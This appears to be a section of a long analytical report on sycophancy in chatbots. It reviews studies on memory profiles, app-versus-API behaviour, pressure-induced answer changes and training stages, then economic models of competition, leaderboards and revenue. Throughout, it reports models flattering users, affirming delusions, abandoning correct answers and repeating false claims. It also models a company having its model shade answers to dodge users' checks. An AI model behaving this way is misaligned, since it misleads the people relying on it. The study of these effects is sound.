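Standard tests start with an empty conversation, whereas a chatbot in daily use may have a lot of information about its user. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) asked 38 students in the United States to use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, and the students sent it an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models about ten everyday conflicts from Reddit in which the community had blamed the person who posted. They counted a reply as sycophantic only if it contained no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

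Each model answered with no context, with a student's whole conversation history, and with a short memory profile that a model had written from that history. The last two columns show the estimated change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
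| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was therefore the least sycophantic of the five without context, but with a memory profile it failed to suggest any wrongdoing in roughly three-quarters of its replies. (Strictly, the 45 points are an estimate for users who were neither men nor liberals, but gender and politics made no significant difference.)

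The profile contained less information than the history it came from, so extra information about the user cannot explain its larger effect. Jain and colleagues suspect the cause was the accompanying instruction to personalise the answer. Length alone also raised the rate. Adding unrelated conversations of similar length, with nothing about the student in them, increased it by 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini. The Llama results deserve less weight because the model produced gibberish with 38% of the real histories, which the researchers had to exclude.

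The results for political explanations were different. The students rated how closely explanations from Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini matched their own politics. Having the history made no overall difference, but when a model could work out a student's views from it, its explanations moved towards those views by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Inappropriate agreement also rose in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiments with short profiles, but the average rise of about seven points suggests a much smaller typical effect than the memory results do, and GPT-5.1's results show that the effect is not inevitable.

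A model's behaviour also depends on the product around it. Researchers usually test models through an API, but most people use an app with its own instructions and filters. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, by Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, tested both routes with 56 conversations of 20 turns each. A language model played a user drawn to conspiracies, grandiose ideas or pseudoscience, and research assistants graded every reply. Harmful behaviour covered sycophancy, escalation, harmful advice and treating delusions as true. In the app, ChatGPT-4o showed about three times as much of it per turn as ChatGPT-5. Through the API, ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much as it did in the app, while ChatGPT-5 showed slightly less.

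When Kirgis and colleagues retested one of the API versions two months later, its behaviour had reversed, although its name had not changed. They had only 14 conversations per combination of model and route, and their graders agreed only moderately. Still, a reversal that large means a published score may no longer apply to the model with that name.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) argues that extra rounds of feedback make sycophancy worse. That would matter for *agents*, models that carry out long tasks and receive corrections along the way, but the experiment did not involve tools or long tasks. Six older models judged whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and the user then challenged their verdicts. The models changed 4% to 11% of their verdicts after a neutral "Are you sure?" When the user claimed that the opposite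 verdict was true, they changed 15.5% to 34%, and average accuracy fell from 60.4% to 54.2%.

The direction of these results is plausible, but the figures are inconsistent. GPT-4.1 initially judged 15 of the 200 reviews to be fake and then reversed 31 verdicts under pressure. At least 16 of those reversals must have gone from genuine to fake, so the share of "genuine" verdicts should have fallen, but Jittham reports that it rose from 92.5% to 96.5%. Unless the model's first answers differed a good deal between conditions, at least one of these numbers is wrong. The headline increase of 12.8 points in "genuine" verdicts also differs from the average of the paper's results for the six models, which is 11.2. "Genuine" verdicts are also a strange measure of agreement, because half of the pressure in a balanced experiment would push towards "fake".

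### False answers about the news

The best-known audits of plain misinformation date from 2025 and concern news. In one, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries grade about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing was the most common fault, with serious problems such as missing or misleading attribution in 31% of answers. Major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated facts, appeared in 20%. The 45% counts sourcing problems as well as inaccuracies, so it is not a rate of false answers, though people often quote it as one.

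NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, takes false claims that are already circulating and asks ten chatbots about each in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and as someone who wants help spreading it. In August 2024 the chatbots repeated the false claim 18% of the time and declined to answer 31% of the time. A year later they repeated it 35% of the time and always answered.

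Much of that apparent decline in accuracy came from the chatbots answering more questions. Of the answers they gave, about 26% repeated the falsehood in 2024 (18 out of 69) and 35% in 2025. NewsGuard blamed web search, which had let the chatbots answer questions about recent events but also exposed them to unreliable sites. Commercial pressure may have contributed, since people dislike a chatbot that will not answer, but the audit cannot show that. Its three kinds of question are more useful for identifying sycophancy, because if a chatbot repeats a claim as often when the question is neutral as when it suggests the user's opinion, that opinion cannot be the reason.

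### Other causes of agreement and error

Several causes besides approval could produce the same answers, and they make different predictions.

| Possible cause | What it predicts | A comparison that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training | More agreement with mistaken users after this stage | The same model before and after |
| Imitation of human text | Agreement already present in the pretrained model | Pretrained model against later versions |
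| Example answers used in post-training | Agreement appears before any preference training | Models trained on different examples |
| Tests that reward guessing | Confident errors, whatever the user believes | Training with and without a penalty for wrong answers |
| Poor sources found by search | Errors that match the retrieved pages | The same question with search off, or with better pages |
| Following instructions too readily | Deference to any claim or command in the prompt | The same claim from the user and from somebody else |

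Guessing is the easiest of these to see in numbers. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is right with probability *p* earns *p* points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, guessing pays only when

p > k / (1 + k)

If a wrong answer loses one point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. If it loses three points, the model should be more than 75% sure. A developer who trains or selects models on tests that don't penalise wrong answers will get confident mistakes even if no user rates an answer. Competition for the top of a leaderboard could still cause this, but the model would be optimised for a test score rather than user approval, and the fix would be to change the scoring rule.

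Cheng and Reshidi propose a less obvious cause, in which a company wants its model to look reliable and never rewards agreement. In their theory, the user has a rough estimate *μ* and the model finds evidence pointing to *s*. The model's best estimate lies between the two:

m = μ + β(s − μ)

Here β runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the model's reliability on the subject. If the user expects 100 and the evidence points to 140, a model with β = 0.9 should answer 136 and one with β = 0.5 should answer 120. An answer far from what the user expects is therefore a sign of a reliable model, so a company with the weaker model would want it to exaggerate by answering above 120.

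That changes if users check surprising answers more often than expected ones. A check tends to expose the weaker model, because its answers are further from the truth on average. Staying close to the user's expectation of 100 avoids some of these checks. If checking rises steeply enough with surprise, the best answer for the model to give to some questions is below the 120 that the evidence supports. That answer is sycophantic by Cheng and Reshidi's definition, because it is closer to the user's expectation than the evidence warrants.

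No company is known to reason this way. Cheng and Reshidi offer the theory partly because it can explain why sycophancy varies by subject. In an experiment they cite, models gave in to a self-declared expert more often on international law than on elementary mathematics. A simpler explanation is that models are more confident in their answers to the mathematics questions.

### Before and after preference training

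Open models allow a more direct test, because some developers publish a copy from each stage of training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three small models at every stage. The figures are the percentages of answers that were sycophantic in the pretrained model, after training on example answers, after preference training and in the final release.

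| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when challenged (SycEval) | 65.9 / 53.4 / 48.0 / 42.6 | 78.4 / 60.5 / 63.8 / 67.9 | 59.0 / 50.9 / 45.1 / 45.7 |
| Matches the user's stated opinion | 71.4 / 91.8 / 91.8 / 91.7 | 71.6 / 79.6 / 81.8 / 93.5 | 72.1 / 84.8 / 92.0 / 93.5 |
| Social sycophancy (ELEPHANT) | 41.2 / 76.6 / 74.2 / 74.5 | 52.9 / 83.9 / 87.9 / 86.8 | 47.5 / 74.5 / 73.7 / 74.0 |

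Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. Across all nine, the score rose by about 0.3 points on average. The large jumps in social sycophancy, of 27 to 35 points, came earlier, when the models learned from example answers. Another large increase, of 11.7 points in OLMo's agreement with users' opinions, came between preference training and the final release, when its developers added reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

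Yang and colleagues emphasise that before preference training, the models already scored at least 92% of what they scored after it. On the opinion test, this percentage is inflated because the test offers two options and a model that ignored the user would still match their view about half the time if users' views were evenly split. Measured by the excess over 50%, Tülu's earlier score was about 83% of its later one, not 92%.

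They also looked inside the models for a pattern of activity that goes with sycophantic answers, and measured how strongly each training dataset triggered it. In all three models, the four datasets that triggered it most strongly were collections of example answers. They acknowledge that this is only suggestive, because triggering the pattern does not prove that a dataset taught the behaviour.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, help to explain why earlier researchers disagreed about the origin of sycophancy. They used multiple-choice questions, so that they could read off the probability a model gave to each option. For a correct answer with probability *p(a)* and a wrong suggestion with probability *p(x)*, the model's lead is

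lead = ln( p(a) / p(x) )

The *push* of a suggestion is how much it reduces this lead, and the model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. In an invented example, one model favours the right answer by 8 to 1, and a user's remark cuts this to 1.25 to 1, so the model keeps its answer. Another model starts at only 2 to 1, and the same push leaves the wrong answer ahead by 3.2 to 1. In a test that counts changed answers, the second model would look sycophantic and the first robust, although the user influenced both equally.

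Yao and colleagues measured 13 versions of five families of models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion weights. Post-training made the typical lead two to twenty times larger, so the post-trained models changed their answers less often when the suggestion came with the question. But the pretrained models were already influenced more by some sources than others, in much the same order. For example, a professor's suggestion had more effect than an unreliable stranger's. Mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of a professor's recommendation, so some of the effect did not come from deference to a source.

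Giving way when challenged in conversation, by contrast, became more common after post-training. When told "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained model gave up its answer more often than its pretrained ancestor, even on questions where it had a large lead. If the user named a wrong alternative in this challenge, post-trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had got right, compared with 12% to 52% when the same suggestion came with the question. Several switched almost as readily when they had been nearly certain. Qwen2.5 was the exception and resisted on its surest answers, so a model can be turned into an assistant without becoming this compliant.

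Preference training had no consistent effect here either. In the Tülu family, the version trained only on example answers gave way most often, and preference training lowered the rate. In the OLMo-2 family, the rate rose at each training stage. The covariance formula given earlier allows for both outcomes.

Yang and colleagues' pretrained models gave way much more often than Yao and colleagues' did, at rates of 59% to 78% on SycEval. The tests differ enough to explain the gap. SycEval's challenges escalate to reasons and citations, which give a model that defers to claims in its prompt more to defer to. Yao and colleagues used a bare objection and checked only the answer letter.

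These results are strong evidence that preference training is not the only source of sycophancy, and that in some small open models it is not the main one. They are weaker evidence about ChatGPT or Claude, because the open models were not trained on ratings from a product's users, and their developers did not choose between versions by measuring how many users returned. Approval may also have influenced the example answers, which developers often have an existing chatbot write. If that chatbot learned to agree from people's ratings, a new model can pick up the habit by imitation before preference training begins.

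There is even less evidence linking misinformation to approval. The news audits did not compare models before and after any stage of training, and the way a chatbot searches is an obvious cause of missing attributions and outdated facts. An audit could go further by asking each question twice, once neutrally and once with the false claim stated as the user's own belief. Errors that appear only in the second version are the ones that agreement with the user could explain. A company could then check whether these errors became more common after it trained the model on its users' ratings.

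## Whether competition between companies makes it worse

A company that makes its chatbot more agreeable can gain in two ways. It can attract people who would otherwise use a rival's chatbot, and it can get people to use chatbots more than they otherwise would. A monopolist could also gain in the second way, so evidence that companies benefit from flattery does not by itself show that competition is the cause.

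If *N* is the total use of all chatbots and *s* is one company's share of it, the company's own use is *sN*. For small changes,

percentage growth in use ≈ percentage growth in s + percentage growth in N

A monopolist already has the whole market, so it can grow only through *N*. Much of the evidence from real products measures the two terms together. When people in OpenAI's A/B test returned more often to the version called HH, some may have been choosing ChatGPT over Gemini and others choosing it over a book or a friend, but the test could not distinguish between them.

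### Two companies

Suppose two companies each offer a chatbot that is either agreeable or candid. If the chatbots differ, 70% of users choose the agreeable one. Otherwise, users split evenly. The table shows one company's share of users.

| | Rival is candid | Rival is agreeable |
|---|---|---|
| Company is candid | 50% | 30% |
| Company is agreeable | 70% | 50% |

Whatever its rival does, each company gains 20 points of market share by being agreeable. Both companies therefore flatter, and each ends up with half the market, the same share as if both had stayed candid. The 30% of users who wanted candour can no longer get it.

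Now suppose that 60% of users check answers and choose the candid chatbot when there is one. Each company then gets more users by being candid, whatever its rival does. It gets 50% instead of 40% if the rival is candid, and 60% instead of 50% if the rival flatters.

Competition can also prevent flattery that a monopolist would choose, if companies want to maximise total use. Suppose that flattery makes each user write 10% more messages. A monopolist would flatter, because its total use would rise from 100 to 110. But in the market where 60% of users choose candour, a company that flattered against a candid rival would have 40% of users writing 10% more, for a total of 44, compared with 50 if it were candid too. Flattery would increase the company's total only if it raised each person's use by more than 25%.

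In the market where 70% of users choose the agreeable chatbot, competition can lead companies to adopt flattery that a monopolist would avoid. Suppose that flattery annoys people slightly over time and lowers their use by 10%. A monopolist would avoid it because total use would fall from 100 to 90. If there are two rivals and neither flatters, each gets 50. If only one flatters, it gets 63 and the other gets 30. If both flatter, each gets 45. Each company gets more use by flattering, whatever its rival does, so both flatter and end up with 45 instead of 50.

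The effect of competition therefore depends on what users reward when they choose between companies. If they choose products the way people chose chatbots in the experiments described earlier, competition would push a very candid chatbot towards the level of agreement that is now normal, but not much beyond it.

### More companies, and users who compare

When there are more companies, one of them can gain users by being candid, even if most people prefer flattery. Suppose that four companies each have 25% of users and all offer flattering chatbots, but 30% of users would choose a candid one. If one company switches to candour, its share rises to 30% and the others fall to about 23% each. With three companies, the same switch would reduce a company's share from 33% to 30%. A candid chatbot helps people who know that they want candour, but the other 70% still get flattery.

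Some people consult several assistants, which changes the companies' incentives. Suppose again that there are two companies, and that 20% of people use both chatbots and count as users of each. When the chatbots behave alike, each company reaches 60% of people, made up of the 20% who use both and half of the other 80%. Suppose also that when the answers conflict, the people who use both find out which was right and stop using the chatbot that flattered them.

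If both companies are candid, one that starts to flatter now wins 70% of the people who use only one chatbot, or 56% of everyone, but loses all those who compare. Its reach falls from 60% to 56%, so it has no reason to start. If both companies already flatter, however, their answers agree and the people who compare them notice nothing. A company that switched to candour would keep the 20% who compare but win only 30% of the rest, for a total of 44%. People who compare can therefore keep candid companies from starting to flatter if they make up more than a sixth of users, but at 20% they cannot get companies that already flatter to stop.

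### Business customers

Companies that build a chatbot into their own service have an extra reason to care about errors, because some errors cost them money. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. In one example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. Each firm's cost per unit of output is

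c = a + b / n^β

where *n* is the effective amount of data used for safety training, *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the size of the penalty for imperfect training, and β is how quickly more data reduces that penalty.

A firm with lower costs can take business from its rivals. Tsoy finds that competing firms therefore generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. Taking business from a rival led to flattery in the first two-company example, but here it leads to fewer errors. The provider has a weaker incentive and may invest too little, because its training benefits every firm that uses the model but it recovers only part of that benefit through its fees.

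The result applies only to errors that hurt the firm. A travel agency may have to compensate a customer who relied on false advice. But an invented detail in a sales pitch, like the silicone watch case in *Moloch's Bargain*, may earn the firm money unless the customer finds out and complains.

### When agreement looks like quality

A user who cannot check an answer may still judge how reliable its source is. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) showed in *Media Bias and Reputation* that such judgements can reward agreement even if the user cares only about the truth. A rational person who is unsure how good a news source is will think better of it when its reports match what they already expected. News companies then slant their reports towards their customers' beliefs to look reliable.

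For example, a user might think that a claim is 70% likely to be true, and that they are equally likely to be talking to a good assistant, which always knows the answer, or a poor one, which gets it right 75% of the time. If both answer honestly, the good assistant endorses the claim 70% of the time and the poor one 60% of the time, so an endorsement is slight evidence that the assistant is the good one.

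Suppose the poor assistant's evidence points against the claim. Combined with the user's starting belief, this evidence makes the claim 56% likely to be false. The table shows the average probability the user will assign to the assistant being the good one.

| What the poor assistant answers | If the user never checks | If the user always checks |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is true, as the user expects | 54% | 25% |
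| The claim is false, as the evidence suggests | 43% | 32% |

The company protects its reputation better by having the assistant agree with the user than by having it follow the evidence, unless the user checks more than about 61% of the time.

Gentzkow and Shapiro show that this kind of slant can leave everyone in the market worse off, including the companies. They predict less of it when people get independent evidence about the truth. Competition can help because a second source may supply that evidence, but only if the two sources make different mistakes. Two chatbots trained on similar text and given the same opinion by the same user may well make the same mistakes.

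Rathje and colleagues' experiments show some sign of this effect, as participants mistook validation for a lack of bias. If people choose products on that basis, a company could gain a reputation for honesty by flattering its users. However, the experiments cannot show whether participants were making a rational inference about quality or simply liked being agreed with.

Cheng and Reshidi point out that Gentzkow and Shapiro's result depends on there being only two possible reports. When the answer is an estimate, such as a number, their own theory gives a weak model a reason to exaggerate, as described earlier. In one of their illustrations, the company advertises a precision of 0.97 but the model's precision on the user's subject is only 0.3. (Precision here is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the model's best estimate gives to its own evidence.) If nobody checks, the company does best by multiplying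 the distance between the model's estimate and the user's expectation by

√(0.97 / 0.3) ≈ 1.80

If a model's best estimate is 120, it would give an answer of 136 to a user who expects 100. The figure falls to about 124 if users check a quarter of all answers. Checking every answer lowers it only to about 121, so uniform checking reduces the exaggeration but never removes it.

Cheng and Reshidi also calculate how common sycophancy would be if people checked surprising answers more often than expected ones. If the precisions stay the same and the chance of a check rises steeply from zero as answers become more surprising, the company would have the model shade about 85% of its answers towards what the user expects. The model would still exaggerate the most surprising answers.

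Their theory includes only one company. It wants to look reliable because it competes for users, who choose whichever assistant they think is best. But the theory suggests how competition could make sycophancy worse. The higher the advertised precision, the more a failed check reveals, and the more a company gains by avoiding checks. If rival companies advertise ever better scores in mathematics while their models stay mediocre on tax law, the theory predicts more sycophancy about tax. The problem fades as the model becomes nearly as good at tax as the advertising implies. It also fades if the model is extremely poor at tax, because the company then has more to gain from exaggeration.

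### When users want the slant

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory, people want the truth and agreement misleads them about who has it. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, start instead from readers who enjoy having their beliefs confirmed. In a 2004 draft, Mullainathan and Shleifer write a reader's satisfaction as

U = u − χs² − φ(n − b)² − P

Here *u* is the basic value of reading the news, *b* is the reader's belief and *P* is the newspaper's price. The facts are a number *d*, and the newspaper adds a slant *s*, so the story it prints is *n* = *d* + *s*. The weights χ and φ are how much the reader dislikes slant and contradiction. The story that satisfies the reader most is

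n = (φb + χd) / (φ + χ)

If the two weights are equal, the story lands halfway between the facts and the reader's belief.

When all readers share the same belief, competition between newspapers lowers the price but leaves the slant unchanged, however many newspapers there are. Readers want some slant, and each company supplies it.

When readers disagree, competition makes the news a typical reader sees less accurate. Suppose beliefs range evenly from −1 to +1, the facts are 0.2, and the weights χ and φ are both 1. A monopolist serving everyone slants towards the middle and prints 0.1. Two competing newspapers print −0.65 and 0.85, as though they were writing for readers at −1.5 and +1.5, beyond the beliefs of any actual reader. Differing this sharply lets them charge more, so they would have less reason to do it if prices mattered less.

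However, a careful person who reads both newspapers may end up well informed. Mullainathan and Shleifer assume that newspapers slant by leaving facts out, not by inventing them, so one newspaper prints what the other omits. They conclude that differences between readers do more for accuracy than competition does.

This protection is weaker for chatbots because a newspaper prints one story for all its readers, while a chatbot writes a separate answer for each user and may have a lot of information about them. Two chatbots that flatter the same person will slant their answers the same way, as newspapers do when all their readers share a belief, so reading both answers recovers few of the missing facts. The user would do better to ask one chatbot the same question from the opposite side, as some Reddit users in Noshin and colleagues' research did.

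In the theory, the benefit of competition for readers who share a belief is lower prices, but many people already use a free version of a language model.

### When companies want the slant

Competition is more likely to help when the distortion comes from the company. According to Chicago Booth's *Truth in Media*, if people value the truth, competition can push news firms towards accuracy when governments or media companies try to distort it, but the benefit is less clear when consumers demand the distortion. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008) also caution that competition between media firms is quite different from competition between ideas. The familiar argument that beliefs converge on the truth when more points of view are heard and defended is about the latter.

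Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove that competition can offset distortions that companies want. In their example, a doctor consults medical chatbots sponsored by drug companies. Each company wants patients to get better, but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug. Although none of the chatbots has the same goals as the doctor, the doctor may do about as well as with a perfectly aligned chatbot.

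The condition is that some weighted average of the companies' goals comes close to the doctor's. Let *u(a, y)* be the value to the doctor of choosing treatment *a* when the patient's condition is *y*, and let *Uᵢ(a, y)* be its value to company *i*. There must be weights *wᵢ*, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c* such that for every treatment and condition

| Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε

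The set of all such averages is the *convex hull* of the companies' goals. With two companies it is the line between their goals, and with three it is a triangle. The doctor's goals only need to lie inside this shape or close to it, even if they are far from every company's own goals.

In a hypothetical example, drug A is worth 0.6 to a patient and drug B is worth 0.5. Each company adds 0.3 to the value of its own drug and subtracts 0.3 from the value of its rival's.

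| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the doctor | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Value to company A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Value to company B | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Average of the two companies | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The companies' biases cancel exactly, so ε is zero.

Suppose that the doctor tries all the chatbots and picks the one that gives the best results, and that the market has settled, meaning that no company can gain by changing its chatbot. The doctor then loses at most 2ε compared with using a perfectly aligned chatbot. If the loss were larger, any company could offer the aligned chatbot and the doctor would switch to it. Since no company can gain by doing so, each must do at least as well from the present results. The present results are therefore at least as good by the weighted average of the companies' goals. That average is almost the same as the doctor's own goals, so the present results cannot be more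 than 2ε worse for the doctor.

Collina and colleagues tested whether such averages exist. They had a language model rate 1,000 ethical dilemmas under 100 versions of the same instructions, and treated the ratings from the original instructions as the user's values. The best weighted average matched those values with about 52% less error than the best single version. For film ratings, with real viewers' scores as the target, the error fell by more than 70%. A plain average performed poorly, so the weights matter. In small simulated markets of up to six companies, adding a second company usually improved results significantly.

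*A Market for Accuracy* (2025) also reports simulations in which companies competing to make predictions for users served them better as the number of companies rose. With three companies, user welfare reached 0.95 out of a possible 1 within one round of competition. Better data made the outcome worse. Welfare reached 1 when the companies could use only two features of the data, but 0.84 when they could use them all. This may be because companies with poorer data make more varied mistakes, so more users can find a company that is right about them.

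For sycophancy, the convex hull condition is hard to meet. Biases cancel only if they point in different directions, and drug companies have opposite interests because each sells a different drug. Suppose two chatbot companies profit by 0.2 and 0.4 respectively when users do what they were already inclined to do. Every weighted average of the companies' biases then favours the user's inclination by between 0.2 and 0.4. All 102 models in Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison leaned towards the user, which looks much more like this case than like the drug companies.

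Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their proof also assumes the doctor can tell which chatbot gives the best results. Their version for less rational users allows random mistakes, but not a consistent preference for agreement. If users mistake an agreeable chatbot for the most helpful one, a company that offered an aligned chatbot would not win them over, and the argument fails at that step.

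A follow-up paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), considers many users with different goals. If companies can tailor their chatbots to each person, a similar condition protects every user. If each company must offer everyone the same chatbot, the market can settle into a state where the chatbots reveal almost nothing useful, because a company may withhold information from all its users to stop some of them from acting on it. This result supports personalisation, but in the experiments by Jain and colleagues, a memory profile made several models much more sycophantic. A company can use personalisation to serve users' interests or to flatter them, and the theory's favourable result depends on the assumption that users can recognise their interests.

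Even where competition leads people to better decisions, it may not benefit society. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) shows that a monopolist's persuasion can produce higher total welfare than competition does when the listener's decision affects other people. For example, exaggerating the danger of driving home after two drinks could misinform the driver but make other people safer.

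### OpenAI's alarms

OpenAI is the best documented case of a company reacting to competition. It declared a "code orange" twice in 2025, for almost opposite reasons. The one in the spring was about sycophancy, and the company put more resources into understanding and reducing it, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced by Low (2025) in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

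*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He wrote that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a list of goals, including raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

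The "code red" followed in December, after Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI on LM Arena, the public leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena. Altman told staff to pause side projects for eight weeks and concentrate on ChatGPT. The memo's top priority was "better use of user signals", and he gave the example that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena". He also called for more personalisation.

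The Journal report suggests why user signals were so attractive. A person who had worked on GPT-4o said that training on them had raised daily use by "a 'wow' bump", well beyond the threshold for statistical significance. This is the closest thing to a figure for how much OpenAI gained from approval training, but it comes from one unnamed person and does not show how much of the increase came from flattery.

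These reports show that competition led OpenAI's managers to put more emphasis on what users like, but not that competition was the only reason. OpenAI had signed computing contracts worth up to $1.4 trillion, and a monopolist with those bills would also want more daily users. The reports also don't show that ChatGPT became more sycophantic as a result. OpenAI says it has limited the influence of user feedback on training and balances it with expert review. Conlon and Schwardmann, whose comparison runs to September 2026, found no upward trend in sycophancy.

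Competition can also cause errors without any flattery, by leaving companies less time to find them. According to the Journal, some employees asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.2 so they could improve it, but executives overruled them.

### Competing for a leaderboard

On a leaderboard, a company can gain only at a rival's expense, because one model's rise is another's fall. LM Arena turns its visitors' votes into ratings using a version of the Bradley-Terry formula, in which a model that leads by *D* points should win a share of votes equal to

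1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A change in manner that made a model win 55% of votes against an otherwise identical version would therefore raise its rating by about 35 points. That can move it up several places when the leading models have similar ratings. As described earlier, Chatbot Arena's visitors strongly favoured answers that agreed with their invalid moral and interpersonal claims, so flattery is one way to win votes.

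The early history of GPT-4o shows how far votes and ability can diverge. According to the Journal report that Low reproduces, versions that OpenAI had trained heavily on user signals improved little on its internal tests of science and reasoning. But when the company entered one anonymously on LM Arena, it did far better than expected. This success on the leaderboard encouraged engineers to keep using those signals to train later versions, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. The gap between the test and leaderboard results does not show that visitors were responding only to flattery, because the internal tests may have missed real improvements in clarity or tone.

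Meta's Llama 4 became the best-known case of tuning a model for the LM Arena leaderboard. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had optimised for conversation, and it reached second place. The version the public could download was different and ranked far lower when LM Arena added it. LM Arena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and it tightened its rules. The new rules made it harder to enter one model and release another, but a company could still tune its released model for the leaderboard.

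LM Arena has also tried to correct for style. Its method adds differences in length and formatting, such as headings and bold text, to the formula for predicting votes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γz))

Here *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two models, *z* is the difference in style between their answers, and γ is the effect of that difference on visitors. The site estimates all of these from the votes and ranks the models by strength alone. This makes padding an answer with bullet points less useful. But unwarranted agreement is harder to measure than length, because somebody has to judge whether the visitor was wrong. The correction can also go too far, since some answers are longer because they contain a necessary explanation.

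### Subscriptions, advertising and charges for use

How a company earns money determines how much it gains when people use its model more often or keep using it for longer. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and sends 300 messages, each of which costs the company one cent to answer. The company keeps $17, or $14 if flattery doubles the number of messages. It still gains if flattery stops the subscriber from cancelling, so it has a reason to keep subscribers but not to increase the time they spend.

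Now suppose that the user pays nothing and each message brings in two cents from advertisers. The company earns $3 from 300 messages and $6 from 600, so longer conversations are more profitable whether or not it has a rival. A provider that charges developers for each use of its model also gains from longer conversations, but the developers see the bill and may object to a chatbot that talks too much.

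Advertising creates a second possible source of slant, because an advertiser may want the chatbot to recommend its product. This is closer to the drug company example, so competition could help, as long as users notice the slant and can switch to another chatbot. In 2025, competition seems to have delayed the problem. The "code red" memo postponed OpenAI's work on advertising so that staff could improve ChatGPT, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s ‘Code Red’ Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT*. Altman had once called the combination of adverts and AI "sort of uniquely unsettling".

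In early 2026, OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT for US users on its free plan and cheapest paid plan, and promised that the adverts would not influence the answers. Even if the company keeps that promise, it will earn more when those users send more messages.

### Selling candour

Some companies have tried to use honesty, or something close to it, as a selling point. Anthropic promised in early 2026 to keep adverts out of Claude and built an advertising campaign around the promise. Elon Musk's company xAI promotes Grok as "maximally truth-seeking". Neither shows that a chatbot will correct a mistaken user, because an assistant without adverts can still flatter and a slogan is easy to adopt.

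Business customers provide somewhat better evidence that trustworthiness sells. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to*, reports that Anthropic had become a favourite with businesses, especially software engineers, because of its coding tools and its reputation for AI safety. The coding tools may have mattered more than the reputation, and a reputation for safety covers much more than candour. Still, the two-company example would lead us to expect customers like these, because programmers can test the code by running it.

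A company can also offer both candour and agreement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by late 2025, OpenAI was letting ChatGPT users choose a personality, with "candid" and "friendly" among the options. This resembles a case that Mullainathan and Shleifer mention briefly, in which a monopolist with two newspapers would slant them differently to suit different readers, but would not make them more extreme than the readers themselves. Offering a choice lets a company keep the users who want candour without imposing it on the rest. But it does little for the users who most need correcting if they choose "friendly", and a candid tone does not guarantee that the facts are right.

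Candour is hard to sell to the public because buyers cannot easily tell whether a model is candid. A large company can test several models on questions it knows the answers to before signing a contract, but someone choosing an app on their phone is more likely to ask about something they do not know.

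## Changing the signals and the incentives

People's preference for agreement makes models sycophantic through several steps, and each remedy acts on a different one. Developers can change the ratings used in training, add a reward for correcting users, or refuse to release a model that flatters too much. Users can learn to discount what a chatbot tells them, and lawmakers can penalise companies for their models' flattery. Some remedies have published results, while others are only proposals.

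### Weighting and filtering feedback

The simplest change is to give user ratings less weight. In the earlier example, training on approval raised the share of agreeing answers from 20% to 65%. Halving the weight on approval would still let that share rise to about 40%. A smaller weight limits the growth of sycophancy but cannot reverse it unless another reward favours correction. It also makes less use of users' ratings on things they judge well, such as whether the tone suits them.

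Filtering removes suspect ratings before training, such as a thumbs up from a user whose message contained a mistake. This requires a way to detect the mistake. Results so far are discouraging. Han and colleagues found that filtering did little to reduce the bias in hearts, and in Williams and colleagues' simulations the model learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations the filter missed.

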